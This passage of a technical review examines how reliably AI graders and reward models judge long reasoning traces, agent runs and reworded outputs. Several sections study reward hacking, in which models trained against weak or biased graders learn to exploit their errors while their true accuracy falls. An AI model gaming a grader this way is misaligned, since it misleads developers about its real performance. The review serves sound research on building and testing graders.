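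Accumulation also makes the first mistake harder to find, since the grader has to mark every earlier step as correct. It can even affect accuracy on individual steps. Under Fan and colleagues' labelling rules, steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. A grader that misses the original mistake may therefore mislabel the steps that depend on it, and a longer run can contain more of them.

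### Getting lost in a long context

A grader that judges each step well in isolation may still fail to find the passage it needs in a long text. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied this by giving the grader a question, a source text of up to 128,000 tokens and two responses, and having it choose the better response.

In their first experiment, Tang and colleagues tested four graders with 8 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on questions about a single document and on a reasoning task. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most did well, and one was nearly perfect on the document questions. By 4,000 tokens, all four had fallen below 50%. The larger models were barely better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

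These low scores partly reflect failures to give a usable verdict, not just poor judgment. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task, where random guessing would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues found that graders given long inputs often didn't follow the required answer format, and that some gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts. They also found that the graders' attention did not connect the responses with the critical parts of the context. This resembles the attention failures on the flip-flop task, but attention patterns alone can't show that the cause is the same.

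More recent results on the same benchmark show that the weakness depends on the model. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the accuracy of a small decision model called Kev-4B was 78.0% with contexts of 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81% at every length. Kev-4B scored 44.4% at 64,000 tokens, but that was four right answers out of nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 14% and 79%.

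Tang and colleagues also developed a way to train graders for long contexts. They pick out the passages that matter for a question, have a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, and then add the other passages back until the context is long. The right verdict stays the same because the added text is irrelevant. With this data and a second stage of training on consistent explanations, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 31.3% to 43.9%. Guessing would score 37.5%, and the best model without this training, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 42.7%. Simply extending another grader's context window helped somewhat on long inputs but made that grader much worse on short ones.

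Researchers could test graders with the same construction. If a grader judges a case correctly with 2,000 tokens of context but misjudges it after someone adds 50,000 irrelevant tokens, the cause can't be a harder question or a larger number of relevant steps. None of the long-output benchmarks described above includes this comparison.

Graders that write out their reasoning are also limited by the length of their own checks. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) examined a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training in checking mathematical solutions. Checks that reached the right verdict were usually under 3,000 tokens, but a large cluster of failed checks ran to 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Many of these long checks repeated themselves or hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Training on 1,000 good examples largely fixed this. The paper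 measured the length of the check, not the solution, but a longer solution gives the grader more to write about, bringing it closer to the limit.

### Process reward models and long reasoning traces

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers have mostly trained them on short, orderly solutions. Reasoning models also produce much longer traces in which they try ideas, abandon them and go back to earlier steps.

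He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 long reasoning traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, and had people mark the faulty sections. They compared process reward models with general language models that they asked to list the errors. The best general model, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8%, and the best process reward model had 29.2%.

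The general models did noticeably worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models' scores changed less, which He and colleagues attribute to the models scoring one section at a time. That explanation is plausible, but these models also had lower scores to begin with, so they had less room to drop. Most of the graders in this experiment are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence about graders in late 2026.

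In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether training on final solutions prepares a grader for long traces. They used 1,000 problems, each with a trace and a final solution from both DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model gave the two models' traces largely overlapping scores, but its scores separated the models more clearly when it graded only the final solutions. This doesn't show which scores were right, because Zou and colleagues compared scores by source model and didn't check whether individual steps were correct.

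Zou and colleagues' second experiment tested the effect of using the scores to choose training data. They used process reward models to rank 59,000 examples, each made up of a trace and a final solution. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each grader's 1,000 top-ranked examples and tested it on mathematics and science questions.

| How the training examples were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
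|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, scoring traces | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring final solutions | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By people | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |

The weakest grader chose worse examples than random selection did. The strongest did much better, but not quite as well as people. Having it score only the final solutions led to only one more correct answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and four more on the 500 problems of MATH500.

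Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the traces' branching and weaker coherence between steps. Long traces differ from short solutions in both length and form, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Similarly, most of the plan checkers' apparent failure on longer plans came from the larger number of objects. Changing the form while keeping the length fixed would test the effect of form separately.

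### A small grader trained on long runs

Scout, a grader with 4 billion parameters, is the best evidence that a small model can grade long runs. Rahman and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, and trained it on 1,904 agent runs from software engineering and computer use, with a label for every step.

The labels didn't come with explanations, so the researchers gave another model the correct labels and had it write an analysis of each run. They kept only analyses whose verdicts matched all the labels. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses, using a context of up to 128,000 tokens. It then wrote its own, and reinforcement learning rewarded the accurate ones.

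Most steps in these runs are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from simply approving everything. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A grader that approves every step has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, so an average of the two would give it 0.5 for finding no mistakes. Rahman and colleagues multiplied them instead and used the reward

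r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · g,

where g is 1 if the verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Approving everything now makes the product zero. If a run has 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones, and Scout wrongly flags 3 of the former and catches 2 of the latter, the product is (24/27) · (2/3), or about 0.59.

For a run with no mistakes, a score of 1 if Scout approves every step and 0 if it flags any replaces the product. A false alarm therefore carries the same penalty whether the run has 10 steps or 100. Longer runs give Scout more chances to raise a false alarm, so the training directly targets the kind of error that accumulates with length.

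Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds the first mistake more accurately than much larger models. They also used it to choose among several attempts at the same task.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
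| Attempt chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 amounts to about five of 89 tasks, and its lead over Gemini 3.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about three of 500. Scout's training runs came from versions of the same two benchmarks, so familiarity with the tasks may have helped. On BixBench, a set of biology tasks not used in Scout's training, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

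These results suggest that the large models' trouble with long runs comes at least partly from their training, since a much smaller model improved after training on labelled runs. They don't show that a grader trained on short runs will work on long ones. Scout's skill carried over to a new subject, but the runs there were mostly shorter than its training runs. The BixBench runs in TRAVERSE averaged about nine steps, while Scout's training runs averaged about 31.

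### What a clean test at one length can establish

Suppose a developer tests a grader on 300 long outputs and the grader makes no errors. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is about 4.9%, so the developer can be roughly 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. In general, if a grader makes no errors on n cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

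Long outputs with reliable labels are expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 research reports averaging 10,000 tokens, or about $3.50 per report. At that rate, 300 reports would cost about $1,060 and 3,000 would cost about $10,600. The developer also needs separate sets of correct and flawed outputs, because correct outputs can't be used to measure how often a grader misses mistakes.

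The 1% limit applies only to outputs like those in the test. If the 300 outputs were correct 20-step solutions, the grader might still reject just under 1% of such solutions. If its false alarm rate per step were the same at every length, it could reject about 9.5% of correct 200-step solutions. If the per-step rate rises with length, because the grader relies on a shortcut or uses long contexts poorly, it could reject far more, and testing more 20-step solutions would not reveal this.

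TRAVERSE contains a small example of a grader doing worse on longer outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised no false alarms on 64 correct science runs, which averaged seven steps, so its false alarm rate on such runs is probably at most about 4.6%. It raised false alarms on 17% of correct software engineering runs, which averaged 36 steps.

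## What if outputs change in form, or training changes them?

A model may phrase an argument in new words, write its answer in a different notation or attempt harder problems, even when its outputs stay the same length. In controlled experiments, graders have lost between a few percentage points and nearly all of their accuracy after changes like these. Such changes are likely whenever a model is trained on a grader's scores, because the training alters what the model writes.

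### The same meaning in new words

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two common kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model runs the prompt x and the response y through a language model, takes the vector h that comes out at the end, and computes the score as a weighted sum of its entries, r = u · h. An implicit reward model has no added part. Its score measures how much more probable the response has become since training began:

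r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. Both kinds learn from pairs of a better and a worse response, and their accuracy is the share of new pairs that they rank correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to produce them. This contradicts one proposed explanation for the earlier observation that implicit reward models generalize worse, which was that they have to learn both. An implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). A model that almost never produces a correct response can therefore become a perfect checker and still almost never produce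 one.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. They trained a billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit version ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit version 98.0%. When the researchers had the implicit version generate routes, none was correct.

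The explicit and implicit models differed much more when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

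To see part of the reason, suppose a model can give four one-word answers and is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No".

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 72% | +0.87 |
| Absolutely | 20% | 12% | −0.52 |
| No | 30% | 4% | −1.90 |
| Never | 20% | 12% | −0.52 |

"Absolutely" and "Never" lose the same share of their probability to "Yes", so their scores stay equal and the grader can't rank them. An explicit reward model can rank them if the language model gives "Yes" and "Absolutely" similar vectors. The analysis by Razin and colleagues shows that, with longer responses, training can even lower the scores of responses that are similar in meaning to the preferred ones but worded differently, which would explain results below 50%.

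They also trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on two realistic datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New responses from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
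| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models also lost almost nine points when the chat responses were paraphrased or translated. Neither design held up better against every change. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not explain why. The last row shows most clearly the risk of relying on a single test, because graders that were 97% accurate on mathematics did no better than guessing on chat and code.

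### New notation and harder problems

Changes in format also cause errors in handwritten checking programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in checkers used for reinforcement learning. In one study, researchers rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checking programs. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

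In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they missed about 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder problem set. They also missed more when stronger models wrote the answers. A language model can recognize many of these equivalent forms, which is one reason to use one as the grader instead.

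But graders also have trouble with harder problems. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave ten graders the answers that one of the programs had rejected, some of which were correct. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct. All ten graders had lower precision on Skywork-OR1 than on MATH, a more standard set of problems. The best grader's precision fell from 94% to 91%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 92% to 64%. Part of the drop occurred because only about 18% of the Skywork-OR1 answers were correct, compared with 24% for MATH, and precision tends to fall when fewer answers are correct.

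Gupta and Joshi report a larger effect for a grader that had no reference answers. The grader wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. It caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer who tests a grader on one model's mistakes could therefore badly overestimate how many of the next model's mistakes it will catch.

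None of these experiments changed only the order of the steps in an argument, so they leave open how much graders depend on it.

### How training changes the outputs

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reason to move away from the outputs on which developers tested the grader. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the grader gives each one a reward r_i. The training program then computes

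A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. The formula contains only the grader's scores, so a bad response that scores well by mistake gets the same boost as a good one. Over hundreds of updates, the model comes to favor whatever scores well, including kinds of response that were too rare at the start to affect the grader's measured accuracy.

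Training against a learned checker can raise a model's reward partly by changing its wording. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a process reward model, then rephrased its responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the model's gain in reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this process on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each grader decided which rubric criteria a response met. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger one agreed on 92% of both.

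Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | New credits the panel rejected | Growth in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
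| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

These percentages could rise even if the grader made no more mistakes. If a model gains six real credits and four false ones early in training, 40% are false. If it later gains only two real credits and four false ones, 67% are false. But the weak grader's rewards also kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so the gap between them did widen. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gains.

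The weak grader may have failed because responses grew longer, and Mahmoud and colleagues examined a narrower version of this explanation. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write responses that meet the rubric. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores, and it stopped shrinking partway through training with the weak grader.

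Responses grew the most with the weak grader, but the gap used to measure progress stopped shrinking there. If longer responses made the gap shrink, it should have shrunk the most with that grader, so length doesn't explain the stall. This comparison doesn't show whether the weak grader made more mistakes on longer responses. Testing that would require comparing its error rates on short and long responses of similar quality.

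The more accurate grader could apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse responses. When the panel models judged the medical responses with the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, which left little for penalizing errors or padding.

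Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel consists of language models that may share blind spots with the graders.

### A grader that tested well and trained badly

Huang, Zeng and colleagues found a sharper separation in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a checking program that passed any answer it rejected to a small grader. They first used an existing language model as the grader, then a version of it that they had trained to check answers. On a fixed test set, the trained grader recognized 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%.

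The researchers monitored the rewards by sampling 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the model's responses as a reference. The trained grader's rewards stayed close to the reference for about 450 training steps. Then the trained grader's rewards surged, while the reference rewards eventually fell steeply and the model's accuracy on separate math tests collapsed.

| Checker used in training | Best average accuracy on six tests |
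|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0% |
| Program and untrained grader | 57.3% |
| Program and trained grader | 55.6% |

The table gives each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse. A short run would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched human ones on ordinary responses, but that check doesn't show how well they match on the unusual responses a model produces late in training.

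This separation doesn't always happen. Huang, Zeng and colleagues repeated the training with a different grader, which had been more robust in their earlier tests and gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout.

### Why some errors average out

Whether a grader's mistakes damage training depends heavily on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and 10% of its responses share a stylistic habit that is equally common in correct and incorrect ones. Grader A gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of responses. Grader B accepts every response with the habit and judges all the others correctly.

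| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at the start | 20% | 5% |
| Average reward, correct response | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average reward, wrong response without the habit | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average reward, wrong response with the habit | 0.2 | 1 |

Given one correct and one wrong response, Grader A scores the correct one higher 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), the wrong one higher 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and both the same in the remaining 32%. Any one comparison may mislead, but over thousands of them the correct responses clearly get more reward. Adopting the habit doesn't increase the reward, so the model can get more only by being right more often.

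With Grader B, a response with the habit always earns 1, while one without it earns 0.5 on average. The model can double its reward by adopting the habit, without getting better at the task. Once every response has the habit, they all earn 1, every A_i is 0, and learning stops. Grader B is then wrong about half of all responses, up from 5%. If the habit also makes correct answers less likely, the reward still stays at 1.

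Another grader might reject correct responses that have the habit. The model would then learn to avoid the habit, and these errors would disappear.

For random errors, Gupta and Joshi give the general formula

average reward = f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) · r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, f₊ is the chance of accepting a wrong response, and f₋ is the chance of rejecting a correct one. As long as f₊ and f₋ add up to less than 1, correct responses earn more on average. For Grader A, the factor in brackets is 0.6.

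In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested these cases by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had the same effect, because the model stopped using that format. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to correct, accuracy stopped improving too early, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer.

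In two other versions, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. One word fit easily into correct solutions, and according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The other word came with a style of answer in which the model stopped doing the arithmetic properly, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the error rate at the start of training can't predict the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but caused only a plateau.

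Errors from a statistical shortcut are unlikely to be random, since they depend on some feature of the output, such as a rare count in the case of a counting network. A model could exploit these errors only if the grader wrongly accepts the affected outputs and the model produces them often enough to be rewarded for them.

### Evidence that training tolerates imperfect graders

Two studies from 2026 are more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, normally rewarding it based on test results. In their main experiment, each time the model saw a problem, they reversed all the test results for the whole group of responses with probability p.

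| Groups reversed | Loss in average score |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | Less than 1 point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | Substantial |

Reversing a whole group turns every A_i into −A_i, so the average becomes

(1 − p) · A_i + p · (−A_i) = (1 − 2p) · A_i.

At p = 20%, the average signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual responses did more damage than reversing whole groups, because it changes how the responses in a group compare with one another. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals, 0.891 with group reversals, and 0.900 with no errors.

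The estimates are also less precise than the table suggests. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Other models may be more sensitive to incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite Lv and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

The model can't learn to cause these reversals, just as it can't learn to cause Grader A's errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye state that their controlled tests don't cover persistent blind spots. They also trained the model once with each of two real graders. Its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller grader, rewards kept rising while the model's true score fell. This would be expected if the model had learned to exploit the grader's errors, but a single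 run isn't enough to establish that.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used real graders throughout. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a selection of 12 graders, and had three leading models score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive grader, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each setting, and Gemma cost 98.8% less to run than the leading models. Graders that agreed more closely with the leading models did not always produce better results. On the full set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46.

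This is good evidence that a grader doesn't have to be expensive or nearly perfect, but weaker evidence that its errors are harmless. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed equally well with the leading models, with F1 scores of 0.76. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma as the grader improved from 0.16 to 0.34, while one trained with Qwen3 8B fell to 0.08. The researchers don't know why the results differed.

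Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues didn't control the mix of errors their real graders made, separate random errors from learnable ones, or run a dedicated test for exploitable biases. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, although responses changed during training. On the legal and financial questions, average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the 5,000-token limit. The researchers can't tell how much of the extra text was useful.

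Even persistent errors do not always damage what a model learns. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined existing software tests that consistently accepted certain wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed performance on problems outside the training set by only 0.20 points. A developer watching only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

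## Does writing out the steps make checking hold at greater length?

Many graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In principle this gets around a model's fixed depth, because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the input. Written steps extend some checks to longer inputs, but how well they work depends heavily on their format, and writing them out can make accuracy much worse on problems that need very long derivations.

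### A state beside every symbol

Suppose a checker receives a light-switch log with the running state written under each entry, along with the claim that the number of toggles is odd.

| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Written state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows from the previous state and this entry? | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

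The log contains four toggles, so the claim is false. The mistake is at step 5, where the written state changes although nobody touched the switch. To find it, the checker only has to compare each state with the previous state and the entry above it. These comparisons involve only the four transitions of the parity automaton, however long the log is.

With the states written down, the checker no longer has to compute parity. It looks for any violation between neighboring entries, as in the door log, where the door must not open right after someone locks it. A C-RASP program can express that kind of rule but not parity. The carries implied by a claimed sum help a checker in the same way.

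A grader often has to write the states itself. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this on parity and nested brackets, and added a recency bias, which lowers a position's attention score the further back it is. These transformers kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on parity strings with an unusual share of 1s, where ordinary transformers had lost accuracy.

The bias suits these tasks because each new state depends on the latest one. It could hurt a grader that needs something from much earlier in a proof. Writing the steps also gives up the transformer's speed advantage, since a log of a thousand entries takes a thousand sequential steps.

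Writing out the steps is not enough by itself. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, trained networks to write out steps for parity on inputs up to length 30 and tested them on inputs up to length 60. With a standard format, the networks failed on the longer inputs. They succeeded with a format that alternates "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and has one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer, so for 1101 the network writes "even, odd, even, odd".

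This odd-looking trace has a C-RASP program. The network compares the number of words written so far with the number of 1s, so it never has to find its place in the input. It doesn't need to memorize a table of answers either, because the comparison works for any count.

### What the 2025 proof assumes

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that ordinary gradient-based training can produce a network whose written steps still work on problems longer than those in training. Each problem gives a starting value for a and a chain of clauses such as b = toggle(a) and c = keep(b). The network writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step it has to find the right clause and apply its action to the latest value.

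For actions like these, where exactly one action leads from any state to any other, the network trains only on chains of one and two steps. It then gets nearly every step right on chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were 1/2, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow chains of around 100 steps, ignoring constant factors.

The proof needs several conditions that a grader would not meet:

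- The network has a single layer and no positional encoding, and most of its attention weights stay fixed at zero.
- Every variable in a problem has its own name, so the network can find the next clause by matching names. Longer problems need more names, which means a larger vocabulary.
- Training happens in stages. The feedforward part learns to apply one action while attention is frozen, and then attention learns where to look.
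- The accuracy in the theorem is the average over steps when the network receives the correct earlier steps. In use, it would have to build on its own.

The naming condition seems the hardest to satisfy in ordinary prose. A long proof may use n for three different things, or refer to "the inequality above".

The guarantee is also much weaker for the five cups. Of the 120 ways to rearrange them, 24 move the ball from the first cup to the third. A network that attends to the wrong clause can still write the right answer, so training pushes it less strongly to focus on the right one. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that the network puts at least 99% of its attention on the relevant clauses at the lengths it has learned. That is enough for it to work at double the length, but irrelevant clauses eventually dilute that attention.

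The proposed remedy is self-training, in which the network solves chains of twice the current length, trains on its own answers, and repeats. Each round doubles the length it can handle, until there are no variable names left. The experiments agree with the theory on both points. The network handled much longer chains for a six-state counter without self-training, but needed the extra rounds for permutations of five objects. Developers might extend a grader the same way, as long as its verdicts at each new length are accurate enough to learn from.

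### A limit for traces with a fixed vocabulary

Earlier theoretical work showed that, with suitable weights and enough written steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Kraus and colleagues found that much less is possible if the solution must also come with a guarantee of length generalization.

Suppose the vocabulary is fixed and a C-RASP program can determine each token of the trace from everything before it. Then any yes-or-no question answered this way provably belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve without writing out any steps. This class includes parity but not tracking five shuffled cups, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

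For a problem outside TC⁰, the theorem implies only that the idealized learner fails again and again on some schedule of test lengths, however long its training inputs become. The test inputs on that schedule might be vastly longer than the training inputs. So the theorem doesn't rule out a network that works at twice its training length, and the self-training result shows that some networks do.

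Two familiar difficulties hinder a general solution. A trace that simulates a computer has to refer to particular memory cells, which is hard when the same symbols occur in many places. It also has to find the latest value written to a cell, which is the flip-flop task.

Kraus and colleagues get around the first difficulty by giving every cell its own label, called a signpost. They get around the second by recording changes in the trace instead of values. The following example shows this for a variable b that starts at 0.

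| Line of code | Ordinary record | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | b is 1 | b: 0 → 1 |
| b = 0 | b is 0 | b: 1 → 0 |
| b = 0 | b is 0 | (no entry) |
| b = 1 | b is 1 | b: 0 → 1 |

A network has to find the latest line in the ordinary record, but it can use counts with the record of changes. For example, if b has changed to 1 twice and to 0 once, b is now 1. Well-formed plans are easier to check for the same reason, since every action in them has to change something.

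With both devices, a trace can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the idealized learner extends to longer inputs, and the trace grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. However, the number of signposts must grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues point out that the variable names in the 2025 proof serve the same purpose, so that proof doesn't conflict with their limit. They also argue that N/2 signposts would be enough for a real model, because its context window is finite, at N tokens.

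In the experiments on permutations of five objects, signposts alone let the networks generalize to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. These results come from the three best training runs, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so typical runs may generalize less well.

They also tested three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on short programs. The models had to give the final values of some variables without any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the code gave each variable's old and new value. A developer could ask the model that writes the code to add such comments for the grader. The grader would then have to check that each comment matches its line, which is another check between neighbors.

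### Broad problems and deep ones

The largest controlled comparison had mixed results. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) introduces PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, such as "if p, then p or q". A model has to decide whether each statement is true. Each statement comes with a record of a proof search, including dead ends and backtracking, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

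Tong and colleagues trained some models to write out this search before giving a verdict and others to answer immediately. They trained both groups only on problems whose proofs were no longer than the median, and both were accurate on new problems within that limit. The test used problems with longer proofs.

The researchers describe each family of statements by its depth (the number of distinct situations the search goes through) and its breadth (the number of different statements of a given size). The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder models, which have 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole problems and 32 billion for the rest.

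| Family of statements | Shape | Immediate answer | Written search | Searches that never reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of "and", "or" and "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "if … then" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Does this item appear in the list? | Narrow, deeper | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

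Pigeonhole problems are variations on the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. They can require exponentially long proofs. Immediate answers outperformed written searches on these problems by up to 50 percentage points. The same reversal between broad and deep families appeared with Gemma and Llama models.

Tong and colleagues suggest that writing out the search helps on broad families because it makes a new problem look more like the training problems, while a model that answers immediately is prone to picking up misleading patterns. Deeper problems need longer traces, so a mistake can affect more later steps, the model has more text to search through, and it may never finish. On the pigeonhole problems, about half of the traces reached the length limit without a verdict. When the models reached a verdict, they were right about 72% of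 the time, so failing to finish accounts for most of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

A similar pattern appeared in a much simpler task, where a one-layer network had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. When the network answered immediately, its accuracy on longer distances fell as the number of chains grew, but this didn't happen when it first listed the symbols in a chain. However, doubling the length of the chains required doubling the network's width for immediate answers and quadrupling it for written lists. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that the pattern isn't limited to logic, but not as an explanation of what the language models do.

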